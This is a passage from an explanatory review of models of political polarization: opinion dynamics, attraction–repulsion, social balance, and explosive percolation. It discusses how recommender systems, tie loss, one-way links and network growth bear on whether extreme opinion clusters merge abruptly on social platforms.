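In each round of the simulation, opinions settle, and then the platform changes the link weights to minimize disagreement. It can change the weights by at most a set fraction of their original size, and it must keep each user's total interaction the same. Without the second condition, it could eliminate disagreement by cutting every link.

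Chitra and Musco ran the model on 548 Twitter users who had discussed a 2013 election in Delhi and 556 Reddit users who had posted in a politics forum. When the platform could change the weights by up to 50 percent, polarization rose about 60-fold in the Twitter network and 700-fold in the Reddit network. The platform changed the weights to reduce disagreement, but in the Reddit network disagreement also rose unless the limit was at least 70 percent.

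These multiples are so large partly because the networks started close to consensus. Polarization cannot exceed N, so it can rise 700-fold only if it starts below about 0.15 percent of the maximum. Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus" and explain it with two communities of equal size, one where everyone's innate opinion is −1 and one where it is 1. If each person has an average of c links to the other community, expressed opinions settle at about ±1/(2c + 1).

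| Links to the other community, per person | Expressed opinions | Polarization, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.2% |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.8% |
| 2 | ±0.20 | 4% |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 11% |
| 0 | ±1 | 100% |

The number of links inside each community does not affect polarization. Polarization rises steeply but smoothly as the last links between communities disappear, with no tipping point.

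Chitra and Musco prevented most of the damage with a small change to the platform's objective, a penalty on the sum of the squared link weights. Each user's total interaction is fixed, so the penalty is lowest when that interaction is spread over many links. This discourages the platform from concentrating it on a few like-minded contacts. With the penalty, polarization rose by at most 4 percent and disagreement by at most 5 percent, however much the platform was allowed to change the link weights.

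The platform in this model represents an engagement algorithm that shows people what they already agree with. But it is also literally tuned for consensus, since its objective is to lower disagreement between users. Separating people does less to serve the objective of a bridging-based ranking, which rewards content that both sides approve of.

### Which links a recommender adds

Veider, Jäger and Tang model two recommenders, one that matches people by opinion and one that suggests friends of friends. The same formula gives a rough comparison of the two. In the two-community model, they differ in how many new links cross between communities.

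Suppose each person has nine links inside their community and one outside it, which puts polarization at 11 percent of the maximum. A recommender then adds ten links per person. If it matches people by opinion, none of the new links connect the two communities, and polarization stays at 11 percent. If it suggests friends of friends, about 18 percent of the new links cross between communities, because one of the two steps to a friend's friend may lead into the other community. Polarization then falls to about 2 percent. If it suggests people at random, half of the new links cross, and polarization falls to 0.6 percent. A recommender that combined similarity of opinion with shared friends would leave polarization between 2 and 11 percent.

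The result is worse if people have a fixed amount of attention. If the ten new links take half of the interaction from the old ones, matching by opinion raises polarization from 11 to 25 percent, while picking friends of friends lowers it to about 7 percent. These comparisons all assume that contact brings people's opinions closer together.

### When distant views repel

The Attraction-Repulsion Model, which Robert Axelrod, Joshua Daymude and Stephanie Forrest published in 2021, lets contact push people apart. *Opinion Dynamic and Social Clustering in a 2D Space* describes its two rules, one for interaction and one for attraction or repulsion, with opinions between 0 and 1. The rules have three settings:

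- **Exposure (E)** determines how often people with different opinions meet. The probability of an interaction halves with every additional distance E between their opinions.
- **Tolerance (T)** is the largest difference at which people still attract each other.
- **Responsiveness (R)** is how far a person moves, as a fraction of the difference. The person moves toward the other if the difference is within T and away if it is larger.

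If T and R are both 0.25, a person moves closer to someone whose opinion is 0.24 away but further from someone whose opinion is 0.26 away. Two people who start 0.26 apart are almost at opposite ends of the scale after six such encounters. Exposure (E) determines how quickly this happens. Two people 0.6 apart interact in 1.6 percent of possible encounters if E is 0.1, but in 25 percent if E is 0.3.

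ASU News' *Computing scenarios for defusing polarized politics* (2021) shows how the model's outcomes, including extreme polarization, vary with tolerance and responsiveness. Axelrod and colleagues found that an intolerant population can avoid extreme polarization if its two sides have little exposure to each other. A recommender that deliberately paired opponents, like the diversity rule in the 2019 model, would increase that exposure.

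Suppose a bridging feed mostly shows posts from the middle of the scale, at 0.5, and people respond to posts as they do to other people. With a tolerance of 0.25, the posts attract everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 and repel everyone else. A person at 0.2 moves to 0.125 after one post, about 0.03 after a second and 0 after a third. The population ends up with a large moderate group and a small extreme group at each end. Johnson and colleagues predicted a similar pattern, but here the feed makes people more extreme, and links between people play no part.

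*Opinion Evolution in Divided Community* uses a different rule but reaches a similar conclusion about contact. In its model, people conform to their own community and do the opposite of what the other community does. The two communities can agree only if the share of links between them is below a critical value, above which the population polarizes. If people sometimes decide independently, a little independence makes polarization easier, but a lot of it prevents any collective pattern from forming.

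In *The complexity of polarization* (2022), political scientist Scott de Marchi disputes the assumptions of the Attraction-Repulsion Model and the advice that follows from them. He argues that the model's results are close to its assumptions, since low tolerance splits the population and high tolerance keeps it in the center, and that the model is hard to falsify because different settings produce nearly any outcome. He also asks why, if intolerance leads to runaway polarization, the American public, which he describes as currently centrist, has not already split.

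De Marchi's most important objection is that research on meetings between political opponents finds both good and bad outcomes, and none of it suggests that such meetings always repel people. De Marchi also cites evidence that limiting people's exposure to opposing views increases polarization.

### More close friends, more division

In *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025) found an abrupt transition that depends on how many close connections people have. In their model, each person has yes-or-no opinions on several issues. Two people are friends if they agree on most issues and enemies if they disagree on most, so changing one opinion can turn a friend into an enemy.

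According to Petrova (2026), in *A computational model explains the sudden rise in societal division*, the simulation repeats three steps:

1. Pick a person at random and reverse one of their opinions.
2. Calculate the person's new level of social stress, which is lower the more they agree with friends and disagree with enemies.
3. Keep the new opinion if stress has fallen. Otherwise restore the old one, apart from a small chance of keeping the change anyway.

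When people have few connections each, the population holds a mix of opinions in small groups. Above a critical number of connections per person, these groups abruptly merge into two large camps of about equal size. The camps hold opposite opinions, and people within each camp agree almost completely.

Each extra connection adds to the stress of holding an opinion that doesn't fit, while the chance of a random exception stays small. This is probably why more connections make people conform. Thurner offers a more psychological explanation in Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025). People with only two friends tolerate a lot to keep them, while people with five can more easily accept losing one. But the model gives everyone the same sensitivity to stress, so this change in tolerance is an interpretation of the result.

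The transition is hard to reverse because the population reunites only after the number of connections falls far below the level at which it split. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

A few stubborn people can also remove the jump. When Thurner and colleagues gave 2 percent of the population extreme opinions that never changed, polarization grew gradually. It also began at fewer close connections per person, about 4.5 instead of about 5, according to Petrova.

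The Complexity Science Hub, Thurner's institute, puts the threshold at three to four close relationships. Thurner and colleagues combined 30 surveys with more than 57,000 respondents in Europe and the United States, and found that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. That is above the institute's threshold but below the one Petrova gives, so whether Western societies have crossed the threshold depends on which figure is used. Over a similar period, from 1999 to 2017, the share of Americans with consistently liberal views rose from 14 to 31 percent, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6 to 16 percent.

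Other researchers doubt that close friendships have increased. A letter by Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst, *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026), is subtitled "The evidence is not there". Górski, Vaccario and colleagues, in *More connections, higher polarization* (2026), agree that the evidence does not fully justify the claimed rise, and note a long-running debate about whether friendship is in decline. They attribute polarization to the growth of weaker ties, such as acquaintances, in which status matters more than keeping relationships consistent. In the networks of Spanish school students they studied, a higher share of weak ties went with more status hierarchy, and more hierarchy went with more hostility between groups. School networks differ greatly from national politics, but weak ties are also the kind a recommender is most likely to add.

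*The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (Mutz, 2025) provides better evidence on political contacts, from two nearly identical American surveys before the 1996 and 2020 elections. Political discussion networks grew between the surveys, partly by including more like-minded people. This fits poorly with an explanation Korbel gives for the model, that better-connected people meet opposing opinions more often.

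In related models, the effect of more connections on polarization depends on how people interact. *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (Pham, Redner and colleagues, 2025) also finds that polarization rises with the number of connections, in a model based on how involved people are in an issue. But *Social polarization promoted by sparse higher-order interactions* (Pérez-Martínez, Lamata-Otín and colleagues, 2025) finds that group conversations increase polarization in sparse networks, by limiting exposure to dissent, and can suppress it when everyone is connected to everyone else.

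Even within the same family of models, the result depends on how people respond to similarity. *Heterophily as a generative mechanism for self-organized synergistic interdependencies* (2026) starts with a polarized population and makes some people heterophilous, meaning they no longer try to be as similar as possible to their friends and as different as possible from their enemies. Polarization falls no matter what fraction of people change.

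### A temporary cut that leaves one extreme camp

*Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* (Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2025) found that showing people less of each other, as a platform might do in response to these results, can replace two opposing camps with a single, more extreme one.

In their model, an opinion x can be any number. Its sign is the side a person takes, and its size is how strongly they feel. Opinions fade toward zero without social contact, and contact with people on the same side strengthens them. If everyone has about the same number of links, the equation is approximately

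dx_i/dt = −x_i + (κ/N) Σ_j g_ij tanh(αx_j),

where κ is the strength of interaction and α is how controversial the issue is. The factor g_ij is 1 if the two opinions are within a tolerance d and 0 otherwise, so people ignore views that are too far from their own. The function tanh limits how much influence any one person can have.

The model has three possible outcomes:

- If κα is less than 1, everyone becomes neutral.
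- If κα is greater than 1, the population can settle on one side, which Hata and colleagues call radicalization.
- If d is also less than κ tanh(αd/2), two opposing camps can persist. A one-sided population is possible in these conditions too, and the starting opinions determine which outcome occurs.

Hata and colleagues simulated 400 people with an average of 20 links each and started them in two camps. When they reduced interaction by 20 percent for a while and then restored it, nearly everyone ended up on the same side and stayed there. Temporarily removing 20 percent of the links had the same effect.

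This follows from the equations. At the simulation's settings (κ of about 1, α = 3 and d = 0.7), the two camps settle at about ±0.43. The gap of 0.86 is wider than the tolerance, d, so they ignore each other. When interaction falls, members of each camp reinforce one another less, and their opinions weaken until the gap is below 0.7. The camps then influence each other, and small imbalances determine which side wins. When interaction returns to normal, each person hears like-minded views from the whole population instead of half of it, and opinions rise to a strength of about 1.0, more than double the original.

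The change has a sharp threshold. Under the formula for two camps, both would survive a lasting 10 percent cut in interaction but not an 11 percent cut. Hata and colleagues could also choose which camp won by cutting interaction within one camp by 20 percent and all other interaction by 10 percent. This worked in a simulation on a real network of Twitter users too. The researchers could not restore the two camps by changing the network alone, and had to push many people's opinions directly, as a propaganda campaign might.

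This is the clearest case in which a platform could achieve consensus and still make opinions more extreme. The platform would score well on a measure of division between users because the two camps have disappeared. But the model doesn't include innate opinions that could keep people from becoming more extreme, and nobody in it reacts against opposing views. Hata and colleagues mention the second omission as a limitation, since studies suggest that some people do react this way.

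### Simulations with language-model agents

Researchers can also simulate users with language models instead of fixed update rules. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026), the agents discussed political issues and chose their own contacts. They gathered in like-minded groups and showed backfire effects, in which contact with an opposing view strengthens the original one. A few agents became very popular. When the researchers gave the agents a random or unchanging network instead, one camp's opinions came to dominate the whole population, so the survival of both camps depended on agents choosing their own contacts.

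In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a social network whose agents could post, repost and follow one another. The network developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite with most of the influence, and extra amplification for polarized voices. The six changes they tested, including a chronological feed and a bridging algorithm, brought only modest improvements and made some outcomes worse. These results cover who follows and amplifies whom, so they don't show whether a bridging feed would change opinions.

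Language-model agents respond to arguments in a more lifelike way than agents that follow a formula. But they were trained on human writing, which includes a lot of partisan argument and discussion of echo chambers, so they may be reproducing how people write about politics more than how people change their minds.

### When extreme opinions themselves percolate

Ramos, Shao and colleagues (2014), in *How does public opinion become extreme?*, studied clusters made up only of people with extreme opinions, whereas the models so far mainly concern how camps form or dissolve in a network. The 2014 model comes closest to a literal percolation of extremes.

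They compare it to bootstrap percolation, in which some people start out active and an inactive person becomes active for good once at least k of their contacts are active. The process repeats until nobody else changes.

Suppose k is 2 and five inactive people are linked in a chain, each with one active friend outside it. Nobody changes, because everyone is one active friend short. If the person at one end gains a second active friend, that person becomes active, which gives the next person a second active friend, and so on to the other end. A large stock of people who are one active friend short can therefore turn a small change into an avalanche. This stock plays a similar role to the powder keg in explosive percolation, but it consists of people about to change their opinions rather than clusters about to merge.

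The opinion rule of Ramos and colleagues is more complicated. Opinions run from −1 to 1 and count as extreme beyond ±0.5. People compare their own opinion q with the average opinion of their contacts, and a stubbornness setting a, between 0 and 1, determines how they respond:

- If the average is on the same side and more extreme, they adopt it.
- If it is on the same side and somewhat more moderate, they don't change.
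- If it is much more moderate or on the other side, their new opinion is the average plus aq.

If a = 0, everyone adopts the average and the population reaches consensus. Ramos and colleagues used a = 1 in all their simulations. At that setting, moderates never make people on their own side more moderate, so only opposition from the other side can restrain them.

As the share of people who start with a positive opinion rises, the model passes through three phases. In the first, people with extreme positive opinions form small, separate clusters. In the second, a giant cluster of them appears. In the third, almost everyone belongs to it. If people have more than about 4.5 links on average, both transitions happen in jumps. With fewer links, the giant cluster grows continuously. To measure how unstable the population was, Ramos and colleagues changed one moderate's opinion to 1 and counted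 how many others became extreme. These avalanches were largest at the transition to the third phase.

A giant cluster of people with extreme opinions can form without any influence between them. If extreme opinions are scattered at random over a random network, the cluster appears once the average person has one extreme contact. With 4.2 links per person, that happens when about 24 percent of people are extreme. Influence makes the cluster's size jump suddenly and causes avalanches of opinion change.

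Ramos and colleagues based the model on a pattern in opinion surveys. In 231 surveys from 59 countries, they compared the share of people who called religion very important with the share who called it at least somewhat important. The first share rose in proportion to the second until it reached about 20 percent, then rose faster. They found similar curves for immigration, abortion, and book and film ratings, but not for votes in a Brazilian election. In France, Italy, Greece and Spain, very negative views of the economy followed the steeper part of the curve after the 2009 debt crisis.

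They take the bend as a sign that people influence one another, because they expect independent opinions to give a straight line. But independent opinions can also give a bend if something shifts everyone's views at once, as a recession that makes everyone gloomier could. Suppose opinion scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people who score above 0 hold a view, while those who score above 1 hold it strongly. As the average rises from −1 to 0 to 1, the share who hold the view goes from 16 to 50 to 84 percent, and the share who hold it strongly goes from 2 to 16 to 50 percent. The strong share grows proportionally faster, although nobody has influenced anyone else.

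The surveys also don't provide evidence for an abrupt transition. Ramos and colleagues fit the religion data best with an average of 4.2 links per person, below the 4.5 needed for a jump. They suggest that social media could raise the average, and that the United States might move abruptly into the extreme phase on religion if the average reached 5. But they inferred the 4.2 from the shape of the survey curve rather than by counting contacts.

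Qian and Asllani (2025), in *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception*, find a jump with a different cause. Their model tracks how far each person has adopted a new opinion, from 0 to 1. People adopt it from their contacts at a rate β and drop it at a rate γ. In ordinary contagion, each contact's influence is proportional to x, the extent to which that contact has adopted the opinion. Qian and Asllani multiply that influence by 1 + αx to represent what they call asymmetric perception, in which people underestimate an opinion that is still weak among their contacts and respond disproportionately once it is strong.

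As γ falls, the new opinion spreads continuously if α is 1 or less and appears in a jump if α is above 1. In the averaged equation, the jump is to (α − 1)/α of full adoption, which is 9 percent for α = 1.1 and 50 percent for α = 2. If γ then rises again with α = 2, the new opinion survives until γ is 12.5 percent above the level at which it took off, and then collapses from 25 percent adoption to zero.

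In Qian and Asllani's model, the opinion that spreads explosively need not be extreme, and the jump can end a division. They simulated 90 people in three communities joined by single links. The new opinion was concentrated in part of the network when α was 1 or less and conditions were close to the threshold, but it took over all three communities almost uniformly when α was 2. They did not estimate α from data on people. When they modeled overestimation of weak opinions instead, the abrupt collapse disappeared.

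### Which assumption decides the outcome

These models give different answers mainly because they use different rules for how people respond to opinions unlike their own. The table compares their results when a platform connects more people who hold opposing views.

| Model | Response to a distant opinion | Effect of more contact between opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chitra and Musco | Attraction, limited by an innate opinion | Less polarization, smoothly |
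| Axelrod and colleagues | Repulsion beyond the tolerance | More polarization if tolerance is low |
| Thurner and colleagues | Enemies push each other apart | Two camps, abruptly, once people have enough connections |
| Hata and colleagues | None beyond the tolerance | Little effect while the camps are far apart |
| Ramos and colleagues | A shift toward it, limited by stubbornness | More moderation, unless one side dominates |

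Evidence about people does not clearly support any of these rules. *How in-person conversations shape political polarization* (Fang, Heuser and Stötzer, 2023) studied a program in Germany that matched strangers for private conversations about divisive political issues. People who talked to someone like-minded became more extreme. Those who talked to an opponent did not move closer to the opponent's views, but they came to think better of people on the other side.

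The first result supports Hata and colleagues' assumption that like-minded people reinforce one another. The second counts against both simple attraction and automatic repulsion, and is consistent with stubbornness. But people who sign up to discuss politics with a stranger are probably more open than most, and an hour of conversation is very different from a few seconds with a post.

Online contact between opponents is often hostile. In *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) used machine learning to separate positive from negative interactions in debates on Twitter, now X. They found that conflict with the other side defines echo chambers better than isolation from it. This supports including both friendly and hostile links in Thurner and colleagues' model. It does not show that hostility changes anyone's opinion, since people who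 already disagree strongly may argue more.

The evidence on density is weaker still. Surveys can measure how many close friends people have, but researchers disagree about how that number has changed, and a rise in polarization at about the same time could have many other causes. For stubbornness, Ramos and colleagues offer only indirect evidence from survey curves, which a shared shift in opinion could also explain.

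Repulsion is the most important of these assumptions for a consensus-seeking ranking. If opposing views repel people, a bridging feed could push those near the extremes further out even as it brings everyone else together. The feed does little harm if opposing views merely fail to persuade. The German result suggests that personal contact does not usually repel people, but posts from strangers may have a different effect.

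### Why these jumps are not explosive percolation

Explosive percolation is a change in who can reach whom, caused by adding links. In most of the models above, the links stay fixed and opinions jump through feedback, as each person who changes makes others more likely to change. The theorem that the product rule's transition is continuous does not apply to such feedback.

The two kinds of change also differ in what happens when their causes are reversed. If a platform removed links in the reverse of the order in which it added them, it would exactly undo an explosive merger. In the models with hysteresis, reversing the conditions doesn't take opinions back through the same states. The two camps in Thurner and colleagues' model outlast the conditions that created them, and the single camp in Hata and colleagues' model persists after interaction returns to normal.

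Two of the models do resemble percolation. In Thurner and colleagues' model, small groups merge into two large camps if only friendly links count, and in Ramos and colleagues' model, clusters of people with extreme opinions merge into a giant one. But in both models people's opinions change which links count, and no selection rule limits the growth of large clusters. In *The effect of social balance on social fragmentation*, a forerunner of the Thurner model, too many connections produce many small, hostile communities instead of two large camps. These communities look more like pockets of extreme opinion, but they are not separate clusters, because hostile links still connect them.

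The two kinds of transition also happen at different link densities. The jumps in opinion require roughly three to five links per person, while the giant cluster appears at one link per person under random linking and about 1.8 under the product rule. At 4.5 links per person, about 99 percent of a random network already belongs to the giant cluster. If a platform gradually connected a population with no links at first, the giant cluster would therefore form before any abrupt turn to extreme opinions, which would happen among people who were already connected.

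## Where real platforms depart from the idealised network

### Nearly everyone is already in one cluster

Facebook's friendship network had percolated years before Johnson and colleagues made their prediction. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) analyzed the 721 million people who had logged in during the previous 28 days and had at least one friend on the site. They had 68.7 billion friendships, a link density of about 95. A single giant cluster contained 99.91 percent of these users, and the second-largest had just over 2,000 members.

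About 650,000 people were outside the giant cluster in May 2011. The study did not measure their opinions, but its figures imply that extreme pockets, as the 2019 model defines them, could have held at most 0.09 percent of the users it covered. The data exclude people with no friends on the site, who would each count as a cluster of one.

If Facebook's whole network ever merged abruptly, it did so early. The site opened to people outside colleges in September 2006. *Four Degrees of Separation* (2011) describes the network as "rather disconnected" in 2007 and 2008, with nearly all pairs of users able to reach each other after 2009. Other young networks have merged quickly. D'Souza and Nagler cite research on the first year of Wikipedia in many languages, which found that most editions grew large, separate groups of articles on different topics, and that these groups linked up within a few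 days. But those links were hyperlinks between articles, and no recommender chose them.

On an established platform, percolation can only occur in a sub-network, meaning some of the users or some of the ties. The obvious candidate is the extreme sub-network, made up of everyone near one end of the opinion line and the links between them. If it percolates, a rumor or a call to action can spread through a fixed share of these people without passing through anyone more moderate. Before that, they were already connected through moderates.

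The friendships among such users have probably percolated too. This requires only that each person reached through a link has, on average, one further link. Ugander and colleagues found that a user with 100 friends had about 40,300 paths to friends of friends (403 per friend), leading to 27,500 different people (275 per friend). If people with some extreme opinion were scattered at random, they would form a giant cluster once they made up between 0.25 and 0.36 percent of users. Friends tend to think alike, which lowers that figure, although very closed groups would raise it.

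An abrupt merger therefore needs a sparser kind of tie, such as regular conversation between extreme users or shared membership of political groups. The nodes can also be whole communities. With 10,000 communities, a giant cluster would appear after about 5,000 random connections, or about 8,900 under the product rule. Jumps are also larger, as a share of the network, in small networks. Based on trends measured in simulations, the largest jump in a network of 10,000 nodes would be about 67 times as large as in one of 3 billion under random linking, and 2.3 times as large under the product rule.

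Because a giant cluster already exists, the platform as a whole cannot merge abruptly, but an abrupt merger among a few thousand communities becomes more plausible. A pocket, now meaning a community outside the giant cluster of its sub-network, is still connected to everyone else through ordinary friendships.

### Ties that end

In the 2019 model, links only accumulate. On a platform, people unfollow one another, moderators ban accounts, and users leave for other sites. If people gain an average of *a* links a month and each link lasts an average of *b* months, the average number of links per person levels off at *a* × *b*. Each mutual link belongs to two people, so link density levels off at half that number. A sub-network whose density levels off below the threshold never percolates, however long the recommender runs.

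Lost ties also make a sudden merger less stable. The product rule adds very few links inside clusters before the giant cluster appears, so the new cluster is close to a tree, a network that splits in two when any link is removed. Cutting one link in a thousand breaks a tree of 700,000 people into about 700 pieces. Further links soon create alternative routes between people, but if ties lapse almost as fast as they form, the large cluster may break up and re-form several times.

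Facebook's friendship network doesn't have this weakness. Random unfriending would have to remove more than 99 percent of friendships to break up the network's giant cluster, according to the same estimate used for the extreme sub-network.

Bans can do far more damage because they remove a person and all their ties at once. *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* (D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2019) describes "explosive immunization", a method for choosing whom to vaccinate. It runs an Achlioptas process with 1,000 candidates to find the people whose removal best breaks up a network. The network typically collapses abruptly in the end, so a platform that banned the best-placed accounts in an extreme sub-network could split it suddenly. But moderators normally ban people for what they post, without considering which clusters they connect.

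Removing ties alone makes an abrupt merger less likely. But Cho (2025) showed in *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression* that a true jump can occur when people move their ties away from large clusters, even if only a limited number do so after each new link.

### One-way ties and very popular accounts

Facebook friendships are mutual, but people on X can follow someone who doesn't follow them back. When links are one-way, "cluster" can mean several things. The closest equivalent to an ordinary cluster is a mutual cluster, in which everyone can reach everyone else along links in the direction they point. A looser measure is reach, the number of people who can be reached from the largest mutual cluster. If direction is ignored, the results for two-way links apply unchanged.

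*Weakly Explosive Percolation in Directed Networks* (Squires, Sytwu and colleagues, 2013) adapts the product rule to one-way links. For each candidate link, this version multiplies the number of people who can reach its start by the number reachable from its end, then adds the link with the smaller product. The table compares the results with those for two-way links. The last column extrapolates the measured trends in the largest jump.

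| Links and measure | Candidates | Links per person at the threshold | Jump remaining when N grows from 1 million to 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, random | 1 | 0.50 | 7% |
| Two-way, product rule | 2 | 0.89 | 59% |
| One-way, reach | 2 | 2.57 | 33% |
| One-way, mutual cluster | 2 | 2.57 | 1% |
| One-way, reach | 3 | 4.86 | about 45% |
| One-way, mutual cluster | 3 | 4.86 | 4% |

Comparing candidates delays percolation much longer when links are one-way, but the growth that follows is less abrupt. Squires and colleagues call this growth "weakly explosive". The term applies only to reach, since the mutual cluster grows roughly as usual.

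Waagen, D'Souza and Lu (2017) found a sharp jump in networks with one-way links. In *Explosive Percolation on Directed Networks Due to Monotonic Flow of Activity*, they ranked users by popularity and made links run from less popular to more popular users. Their second model draws three people and links the two who are closest in rank. This is the alignment rule with a sample of three, except that rank replaces opinion and the links have a direction. Two giant mutual clusters form, one of popular users and one of less popular users, and later merge in what appears to be a true discontinuity.

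The jump depends on how rare reverse links are. A mutual cluster needs loops, which could not form if every link pointed up the ranking. The models add a reverse link only when the same pair is selected twice, and everyone on a path between the two people then joins the same mutual cluster at once.

Waagen and colleagues support their assumption with retweets about the discovery of the Higgs boson, of which only about 1 percent went against the ranking. But they ranked users by retweets, which in itself makes retweets more likely to run toward the top. And 1 percent is far more than the model predicts. The expected number of reverse links in the model is roughly the square of the link density, so at ten links per person there would be about 100 in the entire network. In a network of a million people, 1 percent of the links would be 100,000. With that many reverse links, a mutual cluster would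 probably form much earlier and more gradually.

Very popular accounts, or hubs, are a separate obstacle. In many models of networks with hubs, the share of people with k links falls as k^(−λ), and a smaller λ means more and larger hubs. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Percolation Transitions in Scale-Free Networks under Achlioptas Process*, applied the product rule to these networks by drawing some people as candidates much more often than others.

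| λ | Threshold, 1 million people | Threshold, 10 million people | Estimate for an unlimited network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When λ is below about 2.3 or 2.4, hubs come up so often that both candidate links often lead to the largest cluster, and the rule cannot slow its growth. If the trend for λ = 2.2 continues, the threshold would be about 0.1 links per person in a network of 3 billion. The steep part of the growth curve also gets shorter as the network grows, though it was still visible at 10 million people. When λ is above that range, the merger comes late and abruptly. Cho and colleagues classed it as discontinuous, as researchers at the time classed the transition under the product rule.

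Radicchi and Fortunato (2009) ran a similar study, *Explosive percolation in scale-free networks*, but built their networks differently. According to Bastas and colleagues, the study found that the threshold stays above zero once λ passes about 2.2, but that the transition looks discontinuous only when λ is above 3. The two studies' results differ for moderate hubs, but in both the rule fails when the hubs are largest.

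The number of friends per Facebook user does not follow a power law. In 2011 the median user had 99 friends, the average was 190, and the company capped the number at 5,000. Hubs are therefore a weaker objection for friendship networks than for follower networks, where one account can have tens of millions of followers. On a platform like X, one-way links and hubs both make an abrupt merger less likely.

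### New users keep arriving

The standard models fix the number of people at the start. In growing networks, one person arrives at each step, and a link then forms with some probability. People who arrived earlier have had more time to collect links, so they form a well-connected core early on. *Percolation properties of growing networks under an Achlioptas process* (Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2013) explains that this unevenness makes percolation very smooth when links are random, whereas selection rules produce abrupt growth in fixed networks.

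Selection rules also sharpen the transition in a growing network, but much less. Oh, Son and Kahng analyzed the rule of da Costa and colleagues in *Percolation Transitions in Growing Networks Under Achlioptas Processes* (2020). As before, the smaller the exponent β, the more abruptly the giant cluster's share rises.

| People compared for each end | β, fixed population | β, growing population |
|---|---|---|
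| 2 | 0.0555 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.0104 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.164 |
| 10 | below 0.00001 | 0.055 |

In a growing network, ten people must be compared for each end of a new link to make the transition as abrupt as comparing two makes it in a fixed network. With two people compared per end and a link density one millionth above the threshold, the giant cluster contains about 46 percent of people in the fixed network and 0.2 percent in the growing one, ignoring constant factors. Oh and colleagues remark that researchers would never have mistaken explosive percolation for a discontinuous transition if they had first studied it in growing networks.

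A rule that uses information about the whole network can still produce a true jump in the size of the largest cluster while new people are joining. *Anomalous percolation transitions beyond the BKT transition in growing networks* (2018) suggests that something similar may happen among scientists who write papers together. Large clusters grow more slowly there than they would if collaboration were random, because new researchers join particular research groups.

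The effect of new users depends on how many links form for each one. These models have less than one link per new user, whereas Facebook had accumulated 95 per user by 2011. New users therefore make an abrupt merger less likely on a young, fast-growing platform, where the network is also most likely to be below its threshold, but they have little effect on a mature one. An extreme sub-network also gains members when existing users change their minds, so it can grow quickly even when the platform does not.

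### Recommenders that search everyone

A commercial recommender usually works in two stages. Retrieval quickly reduces a large pool of posts or people to a short list, often by representing users and items as lists of numbers and finding the ones that lie close together. Ranking then scores the short list with a slower, more accurate model. When Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023, it said each request drew about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. The code X released in January 2026 has the same two stages.

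Both numbers are much larger than the two or three candidates in most percolation models. Because retrieval searches a pool that grows with the platform, the theorem that the transition is continuous for a fixed number of candidates may not apply. If a recommender compared 1,500 people by the size of their clusters, even steady arrivals would not smooth the merger. Extending Oh and colleagues' formula far beyond the ten candidates they tested gives a β of about 0.0003.

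Recommenders compare predicted engagement or similarity, and comparing more candidate links makes clusters merge more abruptly only if the comparison steers links away from large clusters. D'Souza and colleagues describe a rule that picks the candidate link with the smallest product of the two people's link counts, which a platform can look up much more easily than cluster size. Comparing more than two candidates under this rule delays percolation further but does not make it more abrupt. The giant cluster emerges in a jump only in the limit where the rule compares every possible link.

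Facebook has used link counts in this way, encouraging people with few friends to add more until they had about 20. Ugander and colleagues found that this produced a small bump in the data at around that number. The encouragement could hardly have caused an abrupt merger, because percolation happens when people have about one or two links on average. At that stage nearly everyone has fewer than 20 friends, so nearly everyone would get the same encouragement.

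Matching people by similarity is more likely to produce a jump, because the alignment rule can build a chain of near neighbors if it compares enough people. Suppose a recommender links a user to whichever of 1,500 randomly drawn people has the closest opinion. Among 3 billion users spread evenly along the opinion line, that person would typically be about a million places away, much too far to form such a chain. A retrieval stage that searched everyone could find the person next to the user on the line. The large number of candidates therefore makes an abrupt merger more likely if the system matches people on one opinion, but has no clear effect if it ranks them by engagement.

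### Exposure is brief and comes in degrees

Percolation theory requires any two people to be either linked or not, but a feed shows a user some authors every day and others once, for a second or two. Anyone applying the theory has to decide how much exposure counts as a link, and the result can depend entirely on that decision.

Suppose a platform has a million users who all post equally often, and each sees 3,000 posts a month from randomly chosen authors.

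| A link means seeing an author at least | Links per person after a month | Giant cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| once | about 3,000 | yes |
| twice | 4.5 | yes |
| three times | 0.0045 | no |

The feed is the same in all three cases. Real feeds return to the same authors much more often than this one, but the problem remains. For a ranking that changes only exposure, an abrupt merger is therefore undefined until someone sets a cut-off. Justifying a cut-off would require evidence that people are influenced only after a certain amount of contact. Exposure also fades, so a link that depends on what someone saw this month disappears next month if the ranking changes.

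A different approach is to measure how far a post spreads, weighting each exposure by the chance that the reader passes the post on. A post can reach a large fraction of users if each share leads, on average, to more than one further share. D'Souza and colleagues describe a model in which this spread is explosive. People who cannot tell whether information is true pass it to the smallest group they have access to, so it stays in small groups for a long time and then suddenly reaches everyone.

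This is the nearest equivalent of the product rule for exposure, but the caution comes from the people sharing rather than a ranking algorithm. The model also places people on a square grid, where each person has only a few neighbors. A bridging-based ranking would tend to work against the pattern, since it shows widely approved posts to both sides from the start.

### Opinions have more than one dimension

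The 2019 model places everyone's opinion on a single line, but real people have opinions on many issues. Someone at the end of the line on immigration may be in the middle on taxes, and whether that person is extreme depends on how we define extreme.

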